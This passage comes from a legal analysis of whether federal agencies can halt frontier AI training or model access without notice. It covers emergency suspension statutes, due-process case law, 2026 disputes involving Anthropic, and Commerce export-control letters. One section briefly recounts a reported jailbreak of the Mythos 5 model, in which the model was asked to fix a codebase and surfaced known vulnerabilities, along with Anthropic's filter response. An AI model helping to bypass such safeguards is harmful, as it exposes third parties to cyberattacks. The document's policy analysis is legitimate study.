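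But a court that fears the consequences can cancel a rule and still leave it in force. In the airport case, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the search requirement while it considered the challenge. The requirement took effect in September 2023, and the airports won in August 2025. Srinivasan then withheld the order that would have put the decision into effect, citing the security risk, until TSA adopted a proper rule or decided it did not need one. He set no deadline and asked only for a status report every 60 days. A developer that won only because the agency skipped the comment period could likewise find its training run still halted.

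## Whether a halt can take effect before the developer is heard

Even if Commerce can skip public comments, Harrow can still object that Commerce ordered it to stop training by midnight without first hearing its side. Congress has given several federal agencies a power of summary suspension, which lets them stop an activity immediately and hear from the affected business afterward, but none of those statutes covers AI training. Commerce would therefore have to defend the missing hearing mainly under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take liberty or property without due process of law. Courts allow the government to act first in a real emergency, but the two courts that considered Anthropic's claim in 2026 disagreed about whether the Defense Department should have heard the company beforehand.

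### Statutes that let an agency act first

| Power | Trigger | Evidence | Speed of review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order against a certificate | Air safety requires immediate effect | No set standard for the emergency; the FAA must prove its case at the hearing | Ruling on the emergency within 5 days of a petition, and on the appeal within 60 | Through the appeal, unless the safety board finds no emergency |
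| Immediately effective Nuclear Regulatory Commission order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful | "Adequate evidence", not mere suspicion | Agency staff must answer a request to lift it within 5 days | Until the agency lifts it or a hearing overturns it |
| Mine withdrawal order | Danger of death or serious injury before anyone can fix the problem | An inspector's finding on the spot | Expedited hearing, with no fixed deadline | Until an inspector finds the danger gone |
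| Emergency pesticide suspension | Imminent hazard, with no time for a prior hearing | Substantial likelihood of serious harm during the ordinary suspension process | Hearing opens within 5 days of a request; a court can review the order at once | Lapses after 90 days unless the EPA moves to cancel the product's registration |
| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) immediate suspension | Imminent danger to public health or safety | Substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse | No fixed deadline for the hearing; a court can dissolve the order | Until agency and court proceedings end |

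The aviation statute provides the fastest independent check. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate at once by declaring an emergency to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that hears appeals. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the board to review that declaration, and the board must rule within five days. Harrow would probably wait more than three times as long for a ruling from a federal judge.

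The FAA can also issue emergency orders to everyone who operates a type of aircraft. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the model's second fatal crash. Boeing supported the grounding, which lasted 20 months. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down immediately because operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant did not restart for two years. An emergency order can remain in force after the emergency has passed because the agency usually decides when the problem is fixed.

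Congress dealt with this risk most directly in the pesticide statute, under which an emergency suspension lapses after 90 days unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts the ordinary process for cancelling the product's registration. But courts have given the EPA wide discretion to decide what counts as an emergency. In 1979 the EPA suspended most uses of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T after a study linked it to miscarriages in Oregon. The judge in *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979) refused to lift the suspension, although he wrote that he would not have ordered it himself on the same evidence. In August 2024 the EPA used the power for the first time in almost 40 years, against the weedkiller DCPA, which can harm unborn babies. The agency had been asking the manufacturer for safety data since 2013. The manufacturer voluntarily gave up its registrations, so no court decided whether such a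 long wait was consistent with an emergency.

Mine-safety law is the closest model for AI training in that it doesn't depend on licensing. The other four powers mostly apply to people who already hold a license, certificate or registration, while a mine inspector can clear a mine whose owner has no federal safety license. So Congress can authorize immediate stops without first creating a licensing system. Mine orders also cover only the part of the mine that the danger affects. But inspectors know what level of methane is dangerous and can measure it in minutes, while scientists do not yet agree on an equivalent measurement for an AI model.

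### The litigation over DEA suspensions

Companies that make, ship or dispense controlled drugs such as oxycodone must register with the DEA. If the agency suspends a registration immediately, the company can go straight to a federal judge, because the statute expressly allows a court to dissolve the suspension. These cases show how judges respond when an agency claims that people will die if a business stays open.

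On February 3, 2012, Cardinal Health, one of the largest US drug distributors, sued over the suspension of its warehouse in Lakeland, Florida. The warehouse had shipped more than 12 million doses of oxycodone to four pharmacies in about three years. Judge Reggie Walton granted a TRO the same day, so the warehouse could keep shipping while he considered the case. On February 29 he refused a preliminary injunction.

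In *Cardinal Health v. Holder* (2012), Cardinal argued that the danger had passed because the company had stopped supplying some of the pharmacies. Judge Walton thought the DEA could reasonably infer future danger from past failures. The agency had suspended the same warehouse in 2007, and Cardinal had promised better controls when it settled that case. The D.C. Circuit declined to block the suspension while Cardinal appealed, and in May the company agreed to a two-year suspension of the warehouse. Walton also refused to block the suspensions of two CVS pharmacies that the warehouse had supplied.

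Other businesses have had more success challenging the DEA in court. In *Norman Bridge Drug Co. v. Banner* (1976), the Fifth Circuit sided with a pharmacy because the DEA's findings did not show an imminent danger. In May 2018 the DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a drug wholesaler, and a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the suspension within days. The DEA withdrew its order later that month and pursued the company through its ordinary procedure, which took five years. In 2019 the agency's in-house judge recommended revoking the wholesaler's registration, and the agency did so in May 2023.

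A judge who freezes a drug suspension for a few weeks may see little risk in doing so, because the DEA has often already investigated the company for months. Commerce would have acted a day after its test, so Harrow could not count on the same quick TRO. But Commerce would lack the kind of evidence that hurt Cardinal most, a record of earlier violations and broken promises, and would be relying on a prediction about a model that Harrow had not finished. Cardinal could also supply customers from other warehouses, whereas Harrow may have only one cluster large enough for its run.

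Whether a halt can take effect before a hearing also depends on how the statute defines an emergency. In 2016 Congress defined "imminent danger" in the drug statute as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued in a 2017 article with Katherine Legel that this made it almost impossible to suspend a distributor, because the harm from a shipment usually comes later and through other people's actions. A finished AI model could present the same difficulty. If a stranger would have to steal it, learn to use it and then build a pathogen in a laboratory, officials might struggle to show that the threat was immediate on the day they stopped the training.

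### Section 558(c) and the missing license

The APA itself limits sudden suspensions, but it protects only license holders. Under 5 U.S.C. § 558(c), before suspending or revoking a license, an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply with the law. It can skip both steps if the holder acted willfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise." The provision comes right after § 558(b), which Judge Lin used against nine agencies in Anthropic's case.

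No federal law requires a license to train an AI model, so a halt on training does not suspend a license. Harrow could point out that the APA defines a license to include any "form of permission". If government scientists had tested an earlier model and raised no objection, Harrow might call that permission. The argument looks weak, because Harrow could have trained the model without asking them.

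An unlicensed AI developer therefore has less protection under the APA than a licensed pharmacy or nuclear plant. The gap is smaller than it seems, because even against a licensed developer, Commerce would invoke the safety exception in any case urgent enough to justify a halt by midnight. But if Congress required licenses for training, § 558(c) would apply, and the agency would have to explain each time why safety required a halt before notice.

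### When the Constitution allows action before a hearing

The usual constitutional test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had cut off George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, without first giving him a hearing in person. The Supreme Court ruled for the government and told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake (and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

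Harrow has a strong private interest because the order stops it from using its half-trained model and the chips it owns or rents. It would also argue that a short conversation could have prevented a mistake. Suppose government scientists tested a research version of the model that lacked the refusals Harrow adds before release. Harrow's engineers could have told them so in five minutes. The scientists might answer that the correction would not change the result because a thief could strip the refusals out, but a judge would probably still think the conversation worth having. The government's interest in preventing a pathogen is also very strong, but a court applying the *Mathews* test would consider what the government would lose by hearing Harrow first. If the model was weeks from completion, the government might lose very little.

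Older cases favor the government. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten and ordered the company to hand them over for destruction. The Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first, because bad food could make people sick and the owner could sue for damages later if the inspectors were wrong. It would help Harrow that the second reason probably does not apply to it, since it probably could not recover the cost of a mistaken halt.

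*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) went further. Federal officials had seized shipments of a food supplement because they thought its label misled buyers. Nobody claimed the product was dangerous, but the Court still allowed the seizures without a prior hearing because the company would get a full trial afterward. Commerce could argue that if a misleading supplement label can justify acting before a hearing, a model that helps people make pathogens certainly can. But *Ewing* long predates *Mathews*, and modern judges usually examine the need for speed more closely.

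Commerce's best precedent is probably *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). The Court upheld a federal law that required inspectors to stop surface mining immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Court relied partly on the law's safeguards. Congress had defined the danger in reasonably specific terms, a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine. A one-page order from Commerce under a general security statute would have none of these safeguards unless officials added them.

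A late hearing can violate the Constitution even if the suspension itself was proper. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled for him because he had no assurance of a prompt one afterward and might have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault. Harrow could make the same argument if Commerce offered a hearing in three months, when Harrow's rivals would already have released their models.

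These protections apply when the government singles someone out. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and the Court held that the state did not owe each owner a hearing. The same principle would probably cover a general ban on training above some threshold, but it would not cover letters to five named developers that each cite a test of that company's model.

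### *Ralls* and *Hesai*

National security alone does not excuse the government from hearing the affected party before it acts. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, some of them near restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had met with the committee but had never seen the evidence against it.

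The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the President decided. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision itself, but the judges thought they could still review whether the process was fair. That would help a developer halted by the President, who is not an agency under the APA.

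The D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to the Defense Department in August 2026. The Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain federal contracts and grants. After Hesai sued, the Department withdrew the listing in October 2024 and immediately relisted the company for additional reasons, without first showing it the evidence. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that Hesai should have received the unclassified materials and a chance to answer them before the decision became final.

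The Department argued that a company with advance notice could hide its ties to the Chinese government by moving assets or concealing who owned it. Garcia accepted that such a risk can justify acting before giving notice, but only if the government makes a "particularized" showing of it. As examples, he cited a yacht that its owner could have sailed away before the police seized it and a foreign mission that the government had to close quickly because of a volatile diplomatic situation. The Department had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was on the list, would use the warning to hide anything.

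Commerce might do better to argue that a developer that learns of a coming halt could copy its half-trained model to a data center abroad or release it to the public that afternoon, and that nobody could undo either step. But Commerce would have to say why it expected this from Harrow in particular. Messages in which executives discussed moving the run overseas would help. A general statement that software is easy to copy would probably fail under *Hesai*, because it applies to every AI company.

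The Department also argued that the missing notice was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered. Garcia replied that the court could not assume a response would have made no difference. This makes the claim easier to win, because Harrow would not have to prove that its engineers would have changed the Secretary's mind.

Although Hesai won, the court left it on the list in the meantime and sent the case back so that the Department could provide the missing process. The court had done the same in two earlier cases about groups the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. Ralls also won only the right to see and answer the evidence, not the right to keep its wind farms.

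A company also has to identify what the government took from it. In a decision issued four days before *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit (2026) recounted that the Department had listed the drone maker DJI without advance notice in 2022, 2024 and 2025. But the judges rejected DJI's due-process claim, as McNabb (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*. DJI had argued that the label broadly shut it out of its trade. Hesai argued that the label damaged its reputation and took away its legal right to compete for government contracts, and Garcia considered the loss of that right enough. Harrow would have less trouble identifying what was taken, because a halt directly stops it from using its own property.

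### Two answers to Anthropic's claim

Anthropic did not see the reasons for its designations before they took effect. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that this violated the Fifth Amendment. Her August order cited *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, and treated Anthropic's loss as the same kind as the one in that case. The government had publicly labeled Anthropic a national security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

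Lin then used the *Mathews* test to decide whether the government had a good enough reason to skip notice. Michael's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation rested on a mistake that the company could easily have corrected beforehand. Lin did not consider the worry about future versions urgent, because the Department decides when to install one and could have listened to Anthropic first.

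The government pointed out that Anthropic could sue or ask the Department to reconsider. Lin did not think a later remedy was enough unless the government had a strong reason for not hearing Anthropic first. She gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, where a warning would let the group move it. The government also could not rely on secrecy, because it had filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

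Lin expected many designations under section 3252 to be constitutional without notice, either because the government could show an emergency or because the target was a foreign actor with no due-process rights. But she held that following the statute does not by itself satisfy the Constitution. That holding would matter to Harrow even if Congress had clearly authorized immediate halts.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due-process claim against the companion designation under section 4713. Judge Katsas wrote that the Department had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then given it a fair chance to object. Judge Henderson's dissent addressed only the definition of supply-chain risk, according to CCIA, so none of the three judges wrote in support of the due-process claim.

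The process that Katsas found sufficient was not especially fast, and the exclusion was in force throughout. Anthropic received the written determination 15 days after the notice, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). On April 17 it asked the Department to rescind the designation, describing this as a request based on evidence already before the court, not a formal request for reconsideration, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026). The Department did not refuse until June, and Anthropic filed its second petition to protect its right to challenge the refusal, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. Anthropic also complained that the government should have told it about the refusal sooner, according to Miller (2026) in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk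 designation, appeals court told*.

The two rulings differ partly because the courts were reviewing different actions. The bans that the President and Hegseth announced on social media came with no process before or after. Section 4713 has an express procedure for urgent cases, and Anthropic eventually got an answer under it. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government relied on this later process in September, when it told the appeals court that Judge Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic there.

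But the facts do not fully resolve the conflict. Lin considered a later chance to object inadequate because nothing urgent had prevented an earlier one, while Katsas gave the later chance much more weight. His ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which other judges of the same court insisted on notice before a final decision and refused to assume that a lack of notice was harmless. The government can distinguish *Hesai* because the Department had used no emergency procedure there and had not reconsidered its decision after a response from the company. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear Anthropic's case, it could settle how the two decisions fit together.

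For now, Harrow would rather litigate in San Francisco and Commerce in Washington. A developer usually has some choice about where to sue, so an agency planning a halt should prepare for a court less favorable to it.

### How an agency could satisfy both courts

Commerce would need to explain in writing why it could not wait even a day or two to hear from Harrow. Officials should estimate when the danger would arise and compare that with the time a short hearing would take, because stating that the model is dangerous is not enough. If the run would finish on Saturday, or if intelligence officials had learned that someone was about to steal the latest saved copy, the case for acting on Friday night would be strong. If the run had six weeks left, officials would need some other reason, such as evidence that Harrow would move the model once it heard about the halt.

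Unlike Michael's memorandum, the explanation should be written, with a date and time, before anyone announces the decision. Officials should also record which milder measures they considered. For example, a temporary ban on copying or releasing the model might address a fear of theft while training continues under supervision.

Commerce should send Harrow the unclassified evidence with the order, not two weeks later as the Defense Department did with Anthropic. If the key test is classified, Commerce could summarize it and show the details to a lawyer or engineer with a security clearance. The Ninth Circuit criticized the Treasury in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) for failing to take steps like these after it froze a charity's assets. The court accepted that the Treasury could freeze the assets without warning, but thought the charity needed to know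 the reasons to answer them.

The order should name an official who will hear Harrow within a day or two and set a date by which that official will decide. The FAA's five-day limit would be a sensible model for the decision deadline. The official should not be the author of the test report and ideally should have authority to lift the halt that night. The order should also expire after a short period, perhaps two weeks, unless Commerce renews it with fresh reasons. These features would make a bare halt look more like the mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel*. They would not give Commerce statutory power to stop training if it did not already have it.

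Harrow should accept the hearing but say in writing that it is not giving up its complaint about the missing notice. In Washington, Anthropic's participation after the event helped the government argue that the company had received a fair chance to object. Refusing to participate would probably be worse, because a judge would wonder what Harrow had to hide, and because persuading the official who stopped the run may be the fastest way to restart it.

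In many cases the agency could avoid the dispute by hearing the developer before the halt takes effect. Commerce had its test result on Thursday and did not serve the order until 7 p.m. on Friday. It could have sent Harrow a two-page summary on Friday morning, heard from Harrow's engineers by video that afternoon, and still stopped the run by midnight.

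## Export-control orders that escape ordinary procedure

The closest real counterpart to Harrow's Friday-evening order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. Like Harrow's, it came from Commerce and took effect at once, without public comment or a formal hearing. But Commerce wrote it as an export control, and Congress has exempted export controls from most of the APA. A developer that receives such an order cannot rely on many of the claims that worked for Anthropic in San Francisco.

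### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model three days earlier. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick now told Anthropic that it needed a license before exporting either model anywhere or providing it to any foreign person, even one inside the United States or employed by Anthropic. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

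The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company did so within hours because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit let Commerce hold a shipper liable for assisting an illegal export even if the shipper did not know the export was illegal. Anthropic could therefore also have feared a penalty for every foreign user it let through by accident.

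The two sides described the security flaw very differently. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

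Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30 the company added that Amazon researchers had found the bypass, and that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

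Anthropic's account is more detailed than the government's and easier to check, although the company had an interest in getting its product back. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe the findings.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. He exempted Anthropic's foreign staff too, but kept the license requirement for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter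 that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them.

Anthropic never sued over the letter, although it already had two pending cases against the Defense Department. A lawsuit would probably not have been faster, since the controls lasted 18 days and Anthropic's San Francisco injunction took effect 24 days after the company sued. Suing could also have harmed talks with the only officials who could lift the controls that week. Anthropic had another reason to want a quick settlement because it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

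### The two powers Commerce cited

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it now needs an export license for specified transactions. Commerce does not publish these letters, and they bind the company immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. Commerce can act alone within a day because, according to Kessler's testimony, a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications.

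A license requirement formally differs from a ban because the company can apply for permission. But Anthropic could not have applied separately for each of its foreign users, and nobody outside the government knew what would persuade Commerce to grant a license. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick for his criteria, his timeline and the name of whoever would decide.

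The first power Lutnick cited was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the methods it lists include "interim controls", such as telling a particular company that its exports now need a license. That sounds like an is-informed letter. But the text on FindLaw covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for an interagency process with a public comment period. Commerce could hardly have completed that process for two models released three days earlier, though it might claim to have identified some broader category before then. It could also argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for comments. The wording favors the developer, because Congress listed interim controls as one way to control technology already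 identified.

The second power was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), an export regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries. BIS's published version names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers the countries in two other restricted groups. But Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners from every country. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

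Commerce could respond that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from London. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that fear some factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country or use.

### Whether using a model is exporting it

Commerce also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021) defines exporting to include sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). When someone in Toronto types a question to Fable, the model stays on its server and only an answer goes to Canada.

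Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough chips run a copy, but ordinary users never receive them. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some who might be needed to fix the flaw. He thought that some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop a restricted hacking tool. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any kind of answer.

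BIS had long treated access to the running model as outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies still rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have that power.

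Commerce's best answer involves distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the company would find it awkward to deny that access can transfer capability. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable version of a program, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The developer seems to have the better argument on an ordinary reading of the law, at least about users inside the country, but a court reviewing an export control may not read the law that way.

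### What § 4821 removes

FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts the functions Commerce exercises under the export-control statute from most of the APA. Commerce therefore does not need good cause to skip public comment. A developer also cannot use § 558(b), under which Judge Lin ruled against nine agencies, or § 558(c), which requires notice before an agency suspends a license.

The exemption also covers the APA's whole chapter on judicial review. A developer therefore cannot argue under the APA that the letter was arbitrary and capricious, even if the government's evidence is weak. It also cannot get a section 705 stay or APA vacatur, and would have to ask for an injunction on some other legal basis. Congress preserved a formal hearing for companies that Commerce tries to fine, but a developer would have to defy the letter to get one, and a willful violation can lead to prison.

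Two kinds of claim remain. The first is that the agency acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal authority, and the leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). In 2020 Commerce put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its list of foreign businesses that generally may not receive American exports, accusing it of using forced labor. The company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the statute provided for listing threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and mentioned human rights only in a different provision.

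Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic, ruled for Commerce. He explained that a challenger must show that Congress has not expressly barred review, that no other route to court exists, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. Another provision let Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the law unless something prohibited it, and Katsas did not treat silence about human rights as a prohibition. He added that courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

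Katsas repeated an earlier description of ultra vires claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw at the end of a football game. The Supreme Court used the same comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The mill's case was also slow, with the appeals court refusing the injunction two years after Commerce listed the company.

Anthropic would have had a stronger ultra vires claim than the mill did. The export statute requires the comment period in § 4817, so an exemption from the APA does not remove it. If Commerce had skipped the comment period entirely, Anthropic could have pointed to a specific command that Lutnick ignored. But if a judge found the wording about interim controls ambiguous, the government would win. The pending bill on remote access would not help Anthropic much, since Katsas gave little weight to an unpassed bill that would have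 expressly covered human-rights abusers.

Moloney (2025) argues in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that the end of judicial deference is especially worrying for agencies like BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". The effect on an is-informed letter may be small, because the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's review provisions, and § 4821 exempts export controls from those provisions.

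The other remaining claims are constitutional. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce should have shown it the unclassified evidence before acting, as *Hesai* requires. Officials could not easily say that a warning would have been dangerous, because they had already asked the company to pause, but they could say that they had heard its side first. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, although that holding would not fully justify restricting customers inside the United States.

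A retaliation claim would have had some support. Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). That request would have made it harder to show that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic.

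### A customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, brought the court challenge on June 23, suing in federal court in Washington in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225. Legion had been building its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a small company could not make up the progress it lost while its engineers had no access to the best model.

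Legion claimed that the order exceeded both the export statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick's letter relied on the export statute, but the emergency powers act was an obvious alternative for the government. That act protects "informational materials", the limit that helped TikTok in 2020, and Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualified. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered cloud access to a model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

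Because Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic, Legion also had to connect its loss to the government. It alleged that Commerce had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply and that Anthropic had acted only under threat of penalties. Those allegations should establish the connection for the Canadian developers, whom the letter directly affected. The connection is less certain for Legion's American staff. Anthropic cut them off because it could not tell its users apart, though the government could easily have predicted that.

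Legion asked the court to vacate the directive and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. Press coverage and legal commentary on the case mention no TRO motion, ruling on emergency relief or dismissal. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion sued, which removed the immediate need for an injunction and gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot.

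Withdrawing an order does not automatically end a lawsuit over it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue challenging his placement on the No Fly List after the government had removed him, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Legion could cite Kessler's July testimony that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers did not cooperate. The government would answer that it had settled this dispute and that Anthropic had improved its safeguards. Even if the case continues, Legion will struggle to show an emergency while Fable 5 is available.

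### Whether the power reaches a training run

Suppose Commerce sends Harrow an is-informed letter instead of the order citing a general security statute. Harrow is training its model in Texas and has no users yet. The export-control statute lets Commerce control "in-country" transfers, but it defines them as changes in an item's use or user within the same foreign country, so moving data between two racks of chips in Texas does not qualify.

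Commerce could restrict Harrow's foreign engineers, because giving them the weights probably counts as a deemed export. That could badly disrupt the run if it depends on them. But Harrow knows its employees' nationalities, whereas Anthropic did not know its users', so Harrow could remove the foreign engineers on Friday night and continue with American citizens and permanent residents. An export letter can therefore shut down a public model much more easily than a private training run. If Harrow planned to copy the half-trained model to a data center abroad, Commerce could require a license for that too, but the run in Texas could continue.

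The government's best legal basis for halting the training itself is a different part of the statute, which covers certain activities of Americans "wherever located". BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) used it to restrict support for some foreign military-intelligence services. Harrow is not working for one, but the same part of the statute also covers activities relating to specific chemical or biological weapons, and government scientists had found that Harrow's model gave workable help with making a pathogen.

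Harrow would reply that it is building a general-purpose model, and that Congress was thinking of Americans who help with an actual weapon. The word "specific" and the statute's focus on exports and foreign threats support that reading. Commerce would point to the provision allowing "any other action" necessary to carry out the law, which Katsas read broadly, and add that nothing in the statute expressly forbids halting a domestic run. Harrow would probably be right about what Congress meant, but that might not be enough for an injunction under ultra vires review.

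Harrow's lawyers should therefore begin by disputing the exemption. Section 4821 applies only to functions exercised "under" the export statute, and Harrow could argue that stopping computation in Texas is not such a function, even if Commerce's letter cites the statute. *Changji Esquel* did not settle this, because the order in that case concerned exports. If the judge agreed with Harrow, it could bring its ordinary APA claims and ask for a section 705 stay.

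## Whether the major questions doctrine blocks an agency halt

If a court reviews Harrow's case under the APA, the company's best argument will be that Congress never gave Commerce the power to stop a training run. Commerce would cite a broadly worded statute about national security or trade. But the major questions doctrine requires clear congressional authorization, not just broad wording, for a power of vast economic or political significance. The doctrine would probably defeat an industry-wide moratorium under any statute now in force. It is less certain to protect a single company, especially if officials cite national security, because the justices disagree about whether it applies in that area.

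### How the doctrine works

During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned many evictions under a 1944 statute that lets it make regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. The ban arguably fit those words, since evicted tenants often move in with other people. But in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court let landlords resume evictions. Health officials had mostly used the statute for quarantines and for animals that carry disease, and the CDC's reading would also have let them order free grocery deliveries to the sick. The Court thought Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to give the agency that much power.

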